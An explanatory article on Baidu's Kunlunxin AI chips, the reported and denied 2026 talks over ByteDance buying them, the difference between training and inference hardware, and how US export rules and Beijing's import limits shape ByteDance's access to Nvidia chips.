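# Baidu's Kunlunxin AI chips and ByteDance: the reported 2026 talks and Baidu's move into selling chips

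## Who are Baidu, Kunlunxin and ByteDance, and what is a merchant chip supplier?

Kunlunxin is a Chinese company that designs AI chips, the processors that do the arithmetic behind chatbots and similar software. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, started it as an internal unit in 2012 and still controls it. Kunlunxin mainly supplies Baidu but also sells to outsiders. In June 2026, The Standard of Hong Kong carried a Reuters report that ByteDance was considering buying its chips. ByteDance owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao. It competes with Baidu for users, advertising and cloud customers, so a purchase would give revenue to a rival and make ByteDance depend on it for equipment.

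### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) are one kind. A neural network consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which software multiplies by other numbers that represent the user's text or picture. One layer of a network takes a list of inputs x and a table of parameters W and calculates y = Wx. Each entry of y is a sum of products (y₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + …). No entry depends on any other, so a chip with thousands of small multiplying circuits can work on thousands of entries at once. An ordinary central processor has far fewer of these circuits and uses much of its area to handle varied instructions in quick succession, which suits an operating system but does little for a neural network.

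The chips reach data centres mounted on boards called accelerator cards. Market researchers usually count cards because manufacturers ship and sell in that unit, according to 배 (2026), in *[中 하드테크 IPO 빅뱅] ⑳쿤룬신, 독자 AI 생태계로 '엔비디아 도전장'*, a profile of Kunlunxin for a South Korean financial news service. The profile cites figures from the research firm IDC that put China's 2025 shipments at about 4 million cards. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million and Chinese suppliers 1.65 million, including 812,000 from Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier. Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000, or 3 percent of the market, level with Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, and well behind Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head.

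### Training and inference

Accelerators do two different jobs, training and inference. Training produces a model. Software feeds the network text, measures how far off its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) was, works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces its answer one token at a time.

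A common rule of thumb is that inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the backward step takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward one. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that comes to 200 billion operations for each token of an answer, and 6 × 10²⁴ operations for a training run over 10 trillion tokens.

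How the work is divided among chips matters more than the factor of three per token. A training run is a single job shared by thousands of chips. They have to exchange their corrections at every step before the next can begin, so one slow chip or connection delays the rest. Their memory has to hold the corrections and several running averages as well as the parameters. Chatbot traffic, by contrast, arrives as millions of small, independent requests. A handful of chips can often hold one copy of the model, and an operator with weaker chips can run more copies. Operators can also store each parameter with fewer digits, which reduces both the memory and the arithmetic needed, usually with a small loss of quality.

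This is why inference can use less powerful chips, but they still need enough memory for the model and must read its parameters quickly enough that the user isn't left waiting for each word. Using a larger number of weak chips also takes up more space and can use more electricity. 巨潮WAVE's *5万GPU芯片大采购背后* (2026), an opinion column about the Chinese chip designer Iluvatar CoreX, describes inference as much the easier task, but also lists fast response, accuracy and low power use among its requirements. "Easier" seems fair for an individual chip, but less so for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The column also notes that inference, unlike training, continues for as long as the product is online, which for ByteDance means as long as people keep using Doubao.

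Suppliers and buyers both plan around the difference between training and inference. Kunlunxin designed its M100 chip for large-scale inference and its M300, due in 2027, for training, according to 배. ByteDance has split its supply chains for training and inference chips, according to *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say* (Lv and Chen, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A chip poorly suited to training ByteDance's next model could therefore still be used to answer Doubao users' questions.

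### Merchant and captive suppliers

A merchant chip supplier sells to any outside customer. Nvidia, for example, sells processors to cloud companies, universities and start-ups, and to Chinese firms where US and Chinese rules allow it. A captive supplier serves only its own parent company. Apple's chip team, for example, designs processors for iPhones and Macs, and other phone makers cannot buy them.

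The two businesses require different skills. A captive unit has one customer, whose software and plans it already knows, and it can do without a sales force or documentation for outsiders. A merchant has to win each order, make its chips work with software it has never seen, and commit to delivery dates. Some companies do something in between and rent out computing time on their own chips through a cloud service, as Google did for years with the accelerator it first designed for its own data centres.

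Kunlunxin began as a captive chip supplier and has partly become a merchant one. It dates back to 2012 as a Baidu unit and now operates independently, though Baidu keeps a controlling stake, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The same report describes Baidu as still its main customer, with outside sales growing over the past two years. When Baidu (2026) announced plans in January to list Kunlunxin's shares in Hong Kong, it called the company "a non-wholly owned subsidiary", which means that other investors already hold part of it. Pandaily's *Baidu Plans Spin-Off of Kunlunxin Chip Unit for Independent Hong Kong Listing* (2026) reported that Kunlunxin should remain a Baidu subsidiary after the listing.

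Kunlunxin's largest customer, Baidu, is also its owner. Most outside buyers could probably accept that as long as Kunlunxin delivers the chips. ByteDance has more reason to hesitate because it competes with Baidu in nearly every market that matters to both companies.

### Where Baidu and ByteDance compete

Baidu built its business on search and the advertising beside the results. It also develops the Ernie family of language models (Wenxin in Chinese), offers an assistant under the Wenxin name, and rents computing power and access to models to other companies through its AI cloud. In the third quarter of 2026, Baidu's advertising revenue fell 22 percent from a year earlier to 11.9 billion yuan, while revenue from what it counts as its new AI businesses rose 37 percent to 13.2 billion, according to company results reported in 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). The two totals seem to overlap,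 because Baidu's 2.4 billion yuan of "AI-native" marketing services fits both descriptions. AI now brings in more than half the revenue of what Baidu calls its general business.

ByteDance became known for its short-video apps, TikTok abroad and Douyin in China. Its chatbot and the models behind it are both called Doubao. Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, sells other companies access to those models and to computing power. Like Baidu, ByteDance has a very large consumer app, a chatbot, a family of models and a cloud business, and it sells advertising.

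Two research firms, QuestMobile and Xsignal, measure how many people they reach. QuestMobile tracks the use of mobile apps in China. *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026) gives its June 2026 totals for whole corporate groups, which count each person once, however many of a group's apps that person opens. *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (三言财经, 2026) gives its ranking of single apps for the first half of the year, and *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (每日经济新闻, 2026) gives its September figures for how often people open each chatbot. Xsignal counts visitors to Doubao's website as well as users of the app. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), written for the newspaper Beijing News, uses Xsignal's June data.

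| Measure (2026) | ByteDance | Baidu | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group, June | 1.259 billion | 1.101 billion | People who used any of the group's apps in the month, each counted once | QuestMobile, in 杨 |
| Main app, first half | Douyin: 1.029 billion | Baidu app: 640 million | Monthly users of that app alone | QuestMobile, in 三言财经 |
| Chatbot users, June | Doubao: 528 million | Wenxin assistant: between 10 and 100 million | Monthly users; for Doubao, app and website together | Xsignal, in 杜 and 罗 |
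| Chatbot use, September | Doubao: 72.0 times | Wenxin: under 20 times | Times the average user opened it in the month | QuestMobile, in 每日经济新闻 |

Baidu and ByteDance largely depend on the same users in China. QuestMobile counted 1.282 billion people on the Chinese mobile internet in June. The two groups' audiences add up to 2.360 billion, so at least 1.078 billion people, about 84 percent of the total, must have used apps from both. Over the year, ByteDance's audience in China grew 7.8 percent, while Baidu's shrank 0.4 percent.

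Baidu's chatbot, the Wenxin assistant, is much less popular than ByteDance's Doubao. In June, Doubao had more than five times as many users, even taking the top of Wenxin's range, and they came back much more often. Doubao's user total had grown by nearly 60 percent since January. QuestMobile's figure for Doubao is lower, at 382 million, probably in part because Xsignal's count includes website visitors. 杜 and 罗 caution that one person can be counted as a user of several chatbots, so these numbers are not market shares, but they leave little doubt about the ranking. Doubao's closest competitors by users are Alibaba's Qianwen and the start-up DeepSeek's assistant, with Baidu's some way behind them. However, the average Doubao user opened it 6.1 percent less often in September than in June.

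Baidu has more to lose in search. People often ask Doubao questions they would once have typed into Baidu. QuestMobile found that search engines had fewer users in June than a year earlier and that those users spent less time on them, and it attributed the decline to AI apps drawing traffic away. Baidu reported that monthly users of its main app fell from 708 million in September 2025 to 604 million in September 2026. It attributed the drop in its AI-native marketing revenue to changing competition and to its decision to put the experience of AI search ahead of short-term income. None of this shows how much of the damage Doubao caused, but Doubao is by far the largest of the new AI apps, so its part is probably not small. The Wenxin figures may also understate Baidu's position somewhat, since people who use Baidu's AI inside its search app don't need to open the separate assistant.

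Kunlunxin's chips are most directly involved in cloud computing, because Baidu's cloud runs on them, but this is also the hardest market in which to compare Baidu and ByteDance. Baidu reports its results as revenue. Its cloud infrastructure revenue reached 8.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 94 percent from a year earlier, and the part from renting out accelerators grew 191 percent, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). Revenue from outside customers who pay by the token on Qianfan, Baidu's platform for access to models, grew 1,159 percent, though that figure means little without the starting amount. Cloud infrastructure revenue has also not risen every quarter, since 배 gives 8.8 billion yuan for the first quarter, more than in the third.

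In June, Volcano Engine instead announced usage, putting the traffic of the Doubao models at more than 180 trillion tokens a day, over ten times the level of a year earlier. Such numbers don't give a reliable market share. 巨潮WAVE gives 120 trillion tokens a day for Doubao in March and 140 trillion for all of China, which would be 86 percent, but the column links Doubao's total to the chatbot's own traffic, which no cloud customer pays for, and a company's count may not follow the same rules as a national one. Revenue and tokens also can't be converted into each other without prices, which differ between models and customers. The figures do establish that both companies sell Chinese businesses computing power and access to models, and that demand for both is growing very fast. Every accelerator ByteDance bought from Kunlunxin would add to the sales of a company that Baidu controls, and could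 end up serving customers that Baidu's cloud business would have liked to have.

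## What was reported in June 2026, and did ByteDance buy?

No public evidence shows that ByteDance has bought chips from Kunlunxin. The idea that it might buy them comes from a Reuters report of 15 June 2026, which was mostly about another Chinese supplier. Two weeks later, a person close to ByteDance told Chinese reporters that the company had no such plans at the time. As of early December, Chinese and English news coverage appeared to include no report of an order or a test of the chips, and no statement on the matter from either company.

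### The Reuters report of 15 June

Two sources, who asked not to be named because the talks were not public, told Reuters that ByteDance was negotiating to buy inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company that designs GPUs. They said ByteDance was also considering a similar deal with Baidu for Kunlunxin chips, and that the details could still change. ByteDance, Iluvatar and Baidu did not reply to requests for comment, nor did Tencent, which one source described as an existing Kunlunxin customer.

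The sources gave much more detail about Iluvatar than about Baidu. The table compares the details in ARY News' *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026), a Pakistani news channel's online copy of the Reuters story.

| Detail | Iluvatar CoreX | Baidu (Kunlunxin) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | In talks | Under consideration |
| Quantity | At least 50,000 chips | Not given |
| Delivery | During 2026 | Not given |
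| Use | Mostly inference | Not given, beyond the word "similar" |
| Model | Not given for the deal itself | Not given |
| Price | Not given by the sources; a broker's estimate for one series | Not given |

Reuters did not describe any negotiations between ByteDance and Baidu. A company can consider a chip without speaking to the seller, for instance by comparing published specifications. "Similar" is also vague, and may mean only that ByteDance would use these chips for inference as well. If it meant a similar quantity, the order would be for 50,000 chips, or about 43 percent of the roughly 116,000 cards that Kunlunxin shipped in 2025, but nothing else in the story supports that reading.

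The sources also said that Iluvatar would become ByteDance's third major Chinese GPU supplier, after Huawei and Cambricon. Kunlunxin was therefore not a major supplier in mid-June, and ByteDance presumably had few of its chips, if any.

Some retellings made the deals sound firmer. ARY News's page description said ByteDance was "in talks" with both companies. On 25 June, 巨潮WAVE wrote that ByteDance had just announced a plan to buy at least 50,000 Iluvatar chips, although ByteDance had not answered Reuters' questions. It treated the 12 percent rise in Iluvatar's shares after the Reuters report as apparent confirmation, but the rise shows only that investors believed the report.

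### How large was the Iluvatar order?

The sources gave no price for the 50,000 chips. Reuters cited a research note by the Chinese broker Huatai Securities, which estimated that Iluvatar's Zhikai series of inference chips sold for an average of 12,000 yuan (about $1,775) each. At that price, the order would cost 600 million yuan, or roughly $89 million.

Revenue from ByteDance would equal about 60 percent of Iluvatar's total 2025 revenue of 1 billion yuan. ByteDance would also take more chips than Iluvatar shipped in 2025, which the research firm IDC put at 45,000 cards, according to 巨潮WAVE. One of Reuters' sources said that Iluvatar had until then mainly supplied government projects, so it had little experience with a buyer like ByteDance.

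The figure could easily be higher or lower than 600 million yuan. Lv and Chen, citing industry sources, reported on 18 June that the talks also covered Iluvatar's Tiangai training chips, which probably cost more. Huatai expected Iluvatar to take in 3.04 billion yuan in 2026 and ship a little over 100,000 chips. Even if a tenth of that revenue came from other products, as in 2025, the average would be around 26,000 yuan a chip, more than twice the Zhikai estimate. The Zhikai price may also change with newer versions. Iluvatar had begun small deliveries of a second generation and planned to mass-produce a third in the second half of 2026. A discount for a large buyer would lower the total.

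No report has given a price for a Kunlunxin sale to ByteDance. The 12,000 yuan figure is one broker's estimate for another company's chips, so it doesn't indicate what Baidu would charge.

The reports also disagree about how far the Iluvatar deal had got. Lv and Chen's sources and Reuters's sources described talks over 50,000 chips. But *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* (Liu, 2026), published the same day in the South China Morning Post, cited two sources who said that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar processors "at a favourable price". ByteDance may have placed a first order and still been negotiating the rest, or the sources may have had different ideas of when a deal counts as done.

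Within four days, three news organisations cited sources for dealings between ByteDance and Iluvatar. Some of these sources may be the same people, but the claim is still much better supported than the one about Kunlunxin, for which only Reuters seems to have had its own sources. 巨潮WAVE also mentioned ByteDance's interest in Kunlunxin, but attributed it only to "news" from the same period. Liu's sources said ByteDance was talking to a few other Chinese chipmakers, which could have included Kunlunxin. Analysts did not name Kunlunxin when they listed for Liu five smaller suppliers competing for ByteDance's orders, though that list may not have been complete.

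### The denial of 29 June

The claim that ByteDance was considering Kunlunxin's chips returned to the news because of Baidu's plan to list Kunlunxin in Hong Kong. On 29 June, The Straits Times published a Reuters story that covered the valuation Kunlunxin was seeking and repeated the claim.

The denial followed at 12:03 the same day, in Yicai's *字节跳动考虑合作百度昆仑芯？* ("Is ByteDance considering working with Baidu's Kunlunxin?"). The brief, only a few lines long, recounts the rumour and then cites a person close to the matter, who said that ByteDance currently had no intention of working with Kunlunxin. The reporter, Lv Qian, had co-written Yicai's story about the Iluvatar talks eleven days earlier and so already had sources on ByteDance's chip purchases.

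Yicai did not say whom this person was close to. A China Securities Journal brief, which appeared online that afternoon as Eastmoney's *接近字节跳动人士回应市场传闻* (2026), attributed the denial to a person close to ByteDance. The two briefs introduce the denial differently but state it in the same words, so they probably come from the same person or from a line that ByteDance's side had prepared for reporters. It's safer to count them as one denial. Neither brief names a spokesperson or quotes an official ByteDance statement.

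### Can both accounts be true?

Both accounts can be true. Reuters' sources were describing mid-June, and the denial was about ByteDance's intentions on 29 June, so ByteDance could have looked at Kunlunxin's chips and lost interest in between. Its engineers could also have been comparing the chips while the people in charge of purchasing had no plan to buy any. The denial was fairly narrow. The person who gave it did not claim that ByteDance had never considered Kunlunxin, and the word "currently" allowed for a later change of mind. The Reuters story of 29 June doesn't contradict the denial, because it only repeated the earlier claim and included no new reporting on ByteDance.

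People on several sides had reasons to talk to reporters. Kunlunxin was preparing to sell shares, and the prospect of ByteDance as a customer would have made them more attractive. The valuation it was seeking rose from $14.7 billion to $50 billion within June, according to the press reports collected in The Next Web's *Baidu’s chip unit Kunlunxin is targeting a $50 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, also reported that Kunlunxin was asking prospective investors to buy chips worth three to seven times their planned investment. Reuters could not verify this. If the report is true, Kunlunxin wanted the same investors to buy both its shares and its chips, and ByteDance's name would have helped it sell both.

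However, nothing shows that Reuters' sources came from Baidu's side. They mentioned Kunlunxin almost in passing, in a story about a competitor's success, which would be an odd way to promote it. They could just as easily have been close to Iluvatar, whose shares rose on the news, or to ByteDance, which might have wanted to show Iluvatar that it had an alternative supplier.

ByteDance had reasons to deny the story whether or not it was true. It competes with Baidu and would hardly want its name used to sell shares in a Baidu subsidiary. Buyers that seem eager also tend to pay more.

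These motives are guesses that support different conclusions, so the timing and source of the two accounts are more useful. The denial came later, from someone close to ByteDance, so it is the better guide to what the company intended at the end of June. The Reuters report is still reasonable evidence that ByteDance had considered Kunlunxin, which wouldn't be surprising for a company already using several Chinese suppliers, but it is weak evidence that a purchase was close.

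### From July to December 2026

It is unclear how the Iluvatar talks ended. On 8 July, *Iluvatar CoreX seeks to raise $850m* (Dina, 2026) still described the company as in talks with ByteDance, nearly three weeks after Liu had reported a purchase. Iluvatar's share price had by then more than tripled since January.

Iluvatar's results for the first half of the year don't show whether the ByteDance deal went through. Revenue rose 192 percent to 946 million yuan, and the company made a net profit of 106 million after a loss of 300 million a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *China's GPU Sector Advances in First Half*, published on 31 August. The increase in revenue, about 620 million yuan, is close to the estimated value of the ByteDance order, but this is probably a coincidence. The half-year ended on 30 June, only two weeks after Reuters had described the deal as unfinished, and Yicai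 Global attributed the growth to sales of computing clusters without naming a customer. The total would include any chips ByteDance had received by then, but there is no way to tell how many. English-language coverage from the rest of the year does not appear to establish whether ByteDance ordered the full 50,000.

ByteDance kept looking for other suppliers. In October it was in advanced talks to buy custom data-centre chips from the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026). MediaTek would tailor these chips to ByteDance, whereas Kunlunxin offers standard products. ByteDance could use both, but a large MediaTek order might reduce its need for Baidu's chips.

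On 7 December, Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* reported that ByteDance had finished pre-training its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Huawei already supplied ByteDance, and Lv and Chen had described Huawei's chips as the ones suited to pre-training. The report therefore doesn't indicate that ByteDance bought chips from Baidu, which Reuters had mentioned only in connection with inference.

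The denial of 29 June seems to be the most recent report on whether ByteDance wants Kunlunxin's chips. A test or small purchase since then could easily have gone unreported. Large buyers usually test a few servers before ordering thousands, and they rarely announce these tests. Even the purchase from Iluvatar was quiet, according to Liu's sources. An order for tens of thousands of chips would be harder to keep secret, especially since Kunlunxin would have had good reason to tell prospective investors about it.

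## Why can ByteDance not simply buy Nvidia chips for its data centres in China?

ByteDance can bring Nvidia's more powerful AI chips into China only if the seller gets a US export licence and Chinese authorities let the chips in. The US was the main obstacle until it relaxed its policy in January 2026. China then kept out most of the chips the US had approved, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. ByteDance can still use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes that harder too.

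### How the US rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, rates chips mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × length of the numbers, in bits

Bit length is in the formula because a chip works faster on shorter numbers. Most accelerators can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so their TPP is about the same at both lengths. If the results differ, the highest one counts. BIS ignores a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia's data sheets often give speeds with sparsity, which are twice as high as those without it.

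The H200, which Nvidia launched in 2024, can do 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and 1,979 trillion without it. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, can do 296 trillion, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The table compares these two chips and the B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, with the main US limits.

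| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below the 2023 limit (TPP of 4,800)? | Below both 2026 limits (TPP of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | No | Yes |
| B200 | 4,500 trillion | 36,000 | about 8,000 GB/s | No | No |

Inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, but TPP does not measure it. The H20 has 15 percent of the H200's TPP but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth, so it is far more useful for inference than one would expect from its TPP.

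### US limits from 2022 to 2025

BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure calculated in much the same way as TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training, met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, versions for China that exchanged data with other chips more slowly but could do AI arithmetic about as fast as the originals. Chinese companies could buy them without a licence.

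The Bureau of Industry and Security ended this a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revised rule dropped the test of connection speed, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also covered some smaller chips with high performance for their area, since a buyer could otherwise have combined several of them. The changes took effect on 17 November 2023. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, described them as closing loopholes in the 2022 rule.

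Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit just under the new limits. One set of controls began at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's TPP was 2,368. Between 1,600 and 2,400, a chip needed a licence only if its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres was at least 3.2. The H20's ratio is about 2.9.

In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to obtain licences for the H20 as well. The published thresholds had not changed, but the new requirement covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed, which were the H20's strengths. Nvidia estimated that the restriction on sales to China cost it $10.5 billion in six months, according to ServerNews' *Baidu полагается на производство ИИ-чипов Kunlunxin на фоне запретов США* (2026), a Russian trade article. In July 2025, the government promised to grant licences for the H20, and in August Nvidia agreed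 to give it 15 percent of the revenue from these sales.

### Permission to sell the H200

According to a legal briefing on JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China, and its competitor AMD could sell the comparable MI325X, in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, followed on 15 January 2026.

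Nvidia still needs a licence for the H200, but its chances of getting one are much better. BIS previously reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 reaches about three quarters of each limit. The B200 exceeds both, so BIS would normally still refuse a licence to sell it to ByteDance.

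The seller also has to meet a long list of conditions:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Sales to China must not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. (A foundry is a factory company that makes chips designed by others.)
- The combined TPP of the chips exported to China may be at most half that of the same product shipped to American customers since its launch. For a single model, this means one chip for China for every two in the United States.
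- The chips must not go to military or intelligence users, or be used for weapons of mass destruction, and such users must not have remote access to them.
- The buyer has to describe its physical security and how it checks its own customers. The seller must also give BIS a list of any cloud customers from China and seven other places who will use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory has to confirm the specifications before each shipment leaves the country, though it may test a sample.

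Only exports from the United States qualify. Nvidia's most advanced chips are made largely in Taiwan, so the company has to bring them to the United States before sending them to China. This lets the government collect its 25 percent as a tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), noted that the government had at the same time raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds.

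Under the new policy, BIS issued licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by a House committee in November and described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips reached Chinese data centres.

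These conditions still seem to apply in early December 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists changes for data centres abroad, for exports to five more countries and for foundries that serve Chinese chip designers, but none to the review policy for direct sales to China.

### How Beijing held back purchases

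China does not appear to have published any law or regulation banning companies from buying Nvidia's chips. The closest public measure was a notice on 31 July 2025, in which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden means of access. The notice did not forbid purchases, but it came weeks after Washington had agreed to allow H20 sales to China again, and buyers could easily have taken it as a warning.

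Most of what is known about Beijing's limits comes from press reports of instructions to individual companies. In September 2025, for example, the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Unpublished instructions are hard to verify, and officials can change them without notice or apply them differently to each company.

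Nvidia's sales support these reports. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, after Washington had agreed to license the H20, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chip. Large orders did not come because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China, according to a summary of Nvidia's earnings call by VectorShift, a software company. Competition probably played some part, but on its own it can hardly explain such a steep fall in sales of a chip that had earned Nvidia billions of dollars.

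The H200 met the same resistance. Six months after the new US policy took effect, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) also quotes him as calling the amount that had reached the mainland and Hong Kong a "very small quantity".

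In August, Beijing began to let some chips in by giving ByteDance and Tencent import licences case by case, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. A day earlier, ServerNews had reported in a Russian article that Beijing was vetoing all purchases, citing an earlier statement by Nvidia that it was not confident China would allow any imports. That article was probably describing the position before the August licences.

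It is unclear where ByteDance could put the chips that Beijing wanted kept out of the mainland. The US case-by-case policy applies only to users in China or Macau, and BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence for a Chinese company's data centre anywhere else. Hong Kong might satisfy both governments, because it is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under US export controls.

Beijing's permission seems to have limited Nvidia's sales more than the US conditions did. Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter in which Beijing issued its import licences, while the US conditions stayed the same. Technopolis News reported that China had been refusing most H200 deliveries. It cited Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, who thinks Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips than continue to rely on better ones from Nvidia. The US conditions could also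 have caused some of the delay, because licensed sales still require laboratory tests and Chinese buyers may have been reluctant to give the US government a list of their cloud customers.

### Nvidia's position in China

Nvidia said on an earnings call on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It has also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the current quarter, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

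The $2.4 billion Nvidia earned before the halt corresponds to about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. That is less than a tenth of the number Washington had approved by May, though the approved total also includes AMD chips. It's unclear how many of the chips Nvidia sold went to ByteDance.

Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Technopolis News interprets it as Nvidia's choice to avoid further conflict with Washington. The timing fits that interpretation, because BIS had released its new rule on data centres abroad a day earlier and Nvidia had just set up a board committee on export controls and national security. But Beijing may also have stopped issuing import licences, which would have prevented Nvidia from shipping the chips.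 Either way, ByteDance couldn't count on further deliveries.

Chinese chipmakers have gained from the restrictions. They took nearly 41 percent of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, according to the Reuters story in ARY News. That figure probably comes from the same research as IDC's count of accelerator cards, which gives Chinese suppliers about 41 percent and Nvidia 55 percent. Because IDC counts a weak card the same as a powerful one, these shares don't measure computing power or revenue.

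In the same June 2026 story, Reuters cites Huang's statement that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had effectively fallen to zero. The two figures cover different periods. Nvidia's 55 percent share is for all of 2025, including the months before the H20 restriction, and probably also includes many weaker cards that needed no licence. Huang was referring to 2026, when Nvidia was selling almost none of its data-centre chips in China. Sales from August to October then raised its share above zero for a while. Chinese companies also still own the Nvidia chips they bought in earlier years, and neither government has stopped them from using those chips.

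### What can ByteDance do abroad?

ByteDance needs computing power abroad because TikTok's users are outside China. It has also looked overseas for chips it couldn't buy at home. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend about $5.5 billion on AI chips in China that year and about $6.8 billion abroad, where it wanted Nvidia's advanced chips for training.

Owning those chips is difficult even outside China. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a US licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips go. ByteDance is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Beijing, so the requirement also applies to its subsidiaries in Singapore or Malaysia. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), some companies wondered whether the requirement was still valid after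 the Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce a broader Biden-era rule. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement was still valid (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

Renting was much easier until November 2026. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips, keep them outside China and rent them to ByteDance, whose engineers could use them from Beijing.

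The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of this route on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, and data centres that work together count as a single site. The limit comes to 757 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832) or 333 B200s (12,000,000 ÷ 36,000).

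A cluster of that size is still useful. A combined TPP of 12 million corresponds to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second, and chips fairly typically reach 40 percent of their maximum speed. At that rate, a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier, would take about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. The leading models need many times more computation, so ByteDance would have trouble training a competitive one on a cluster below the threshold. Inference would suffer less, because ByteDance could spread users' requests across several unconnected data centres.

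The rule does not require a licence for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on TikTok. This exception should cover a large part of ByteDance's overseas computing, but would not normally cover a chatbot or a language model. Data centres that were already providing computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS will decide case by case, and it's too early to know how many licences it will grant.

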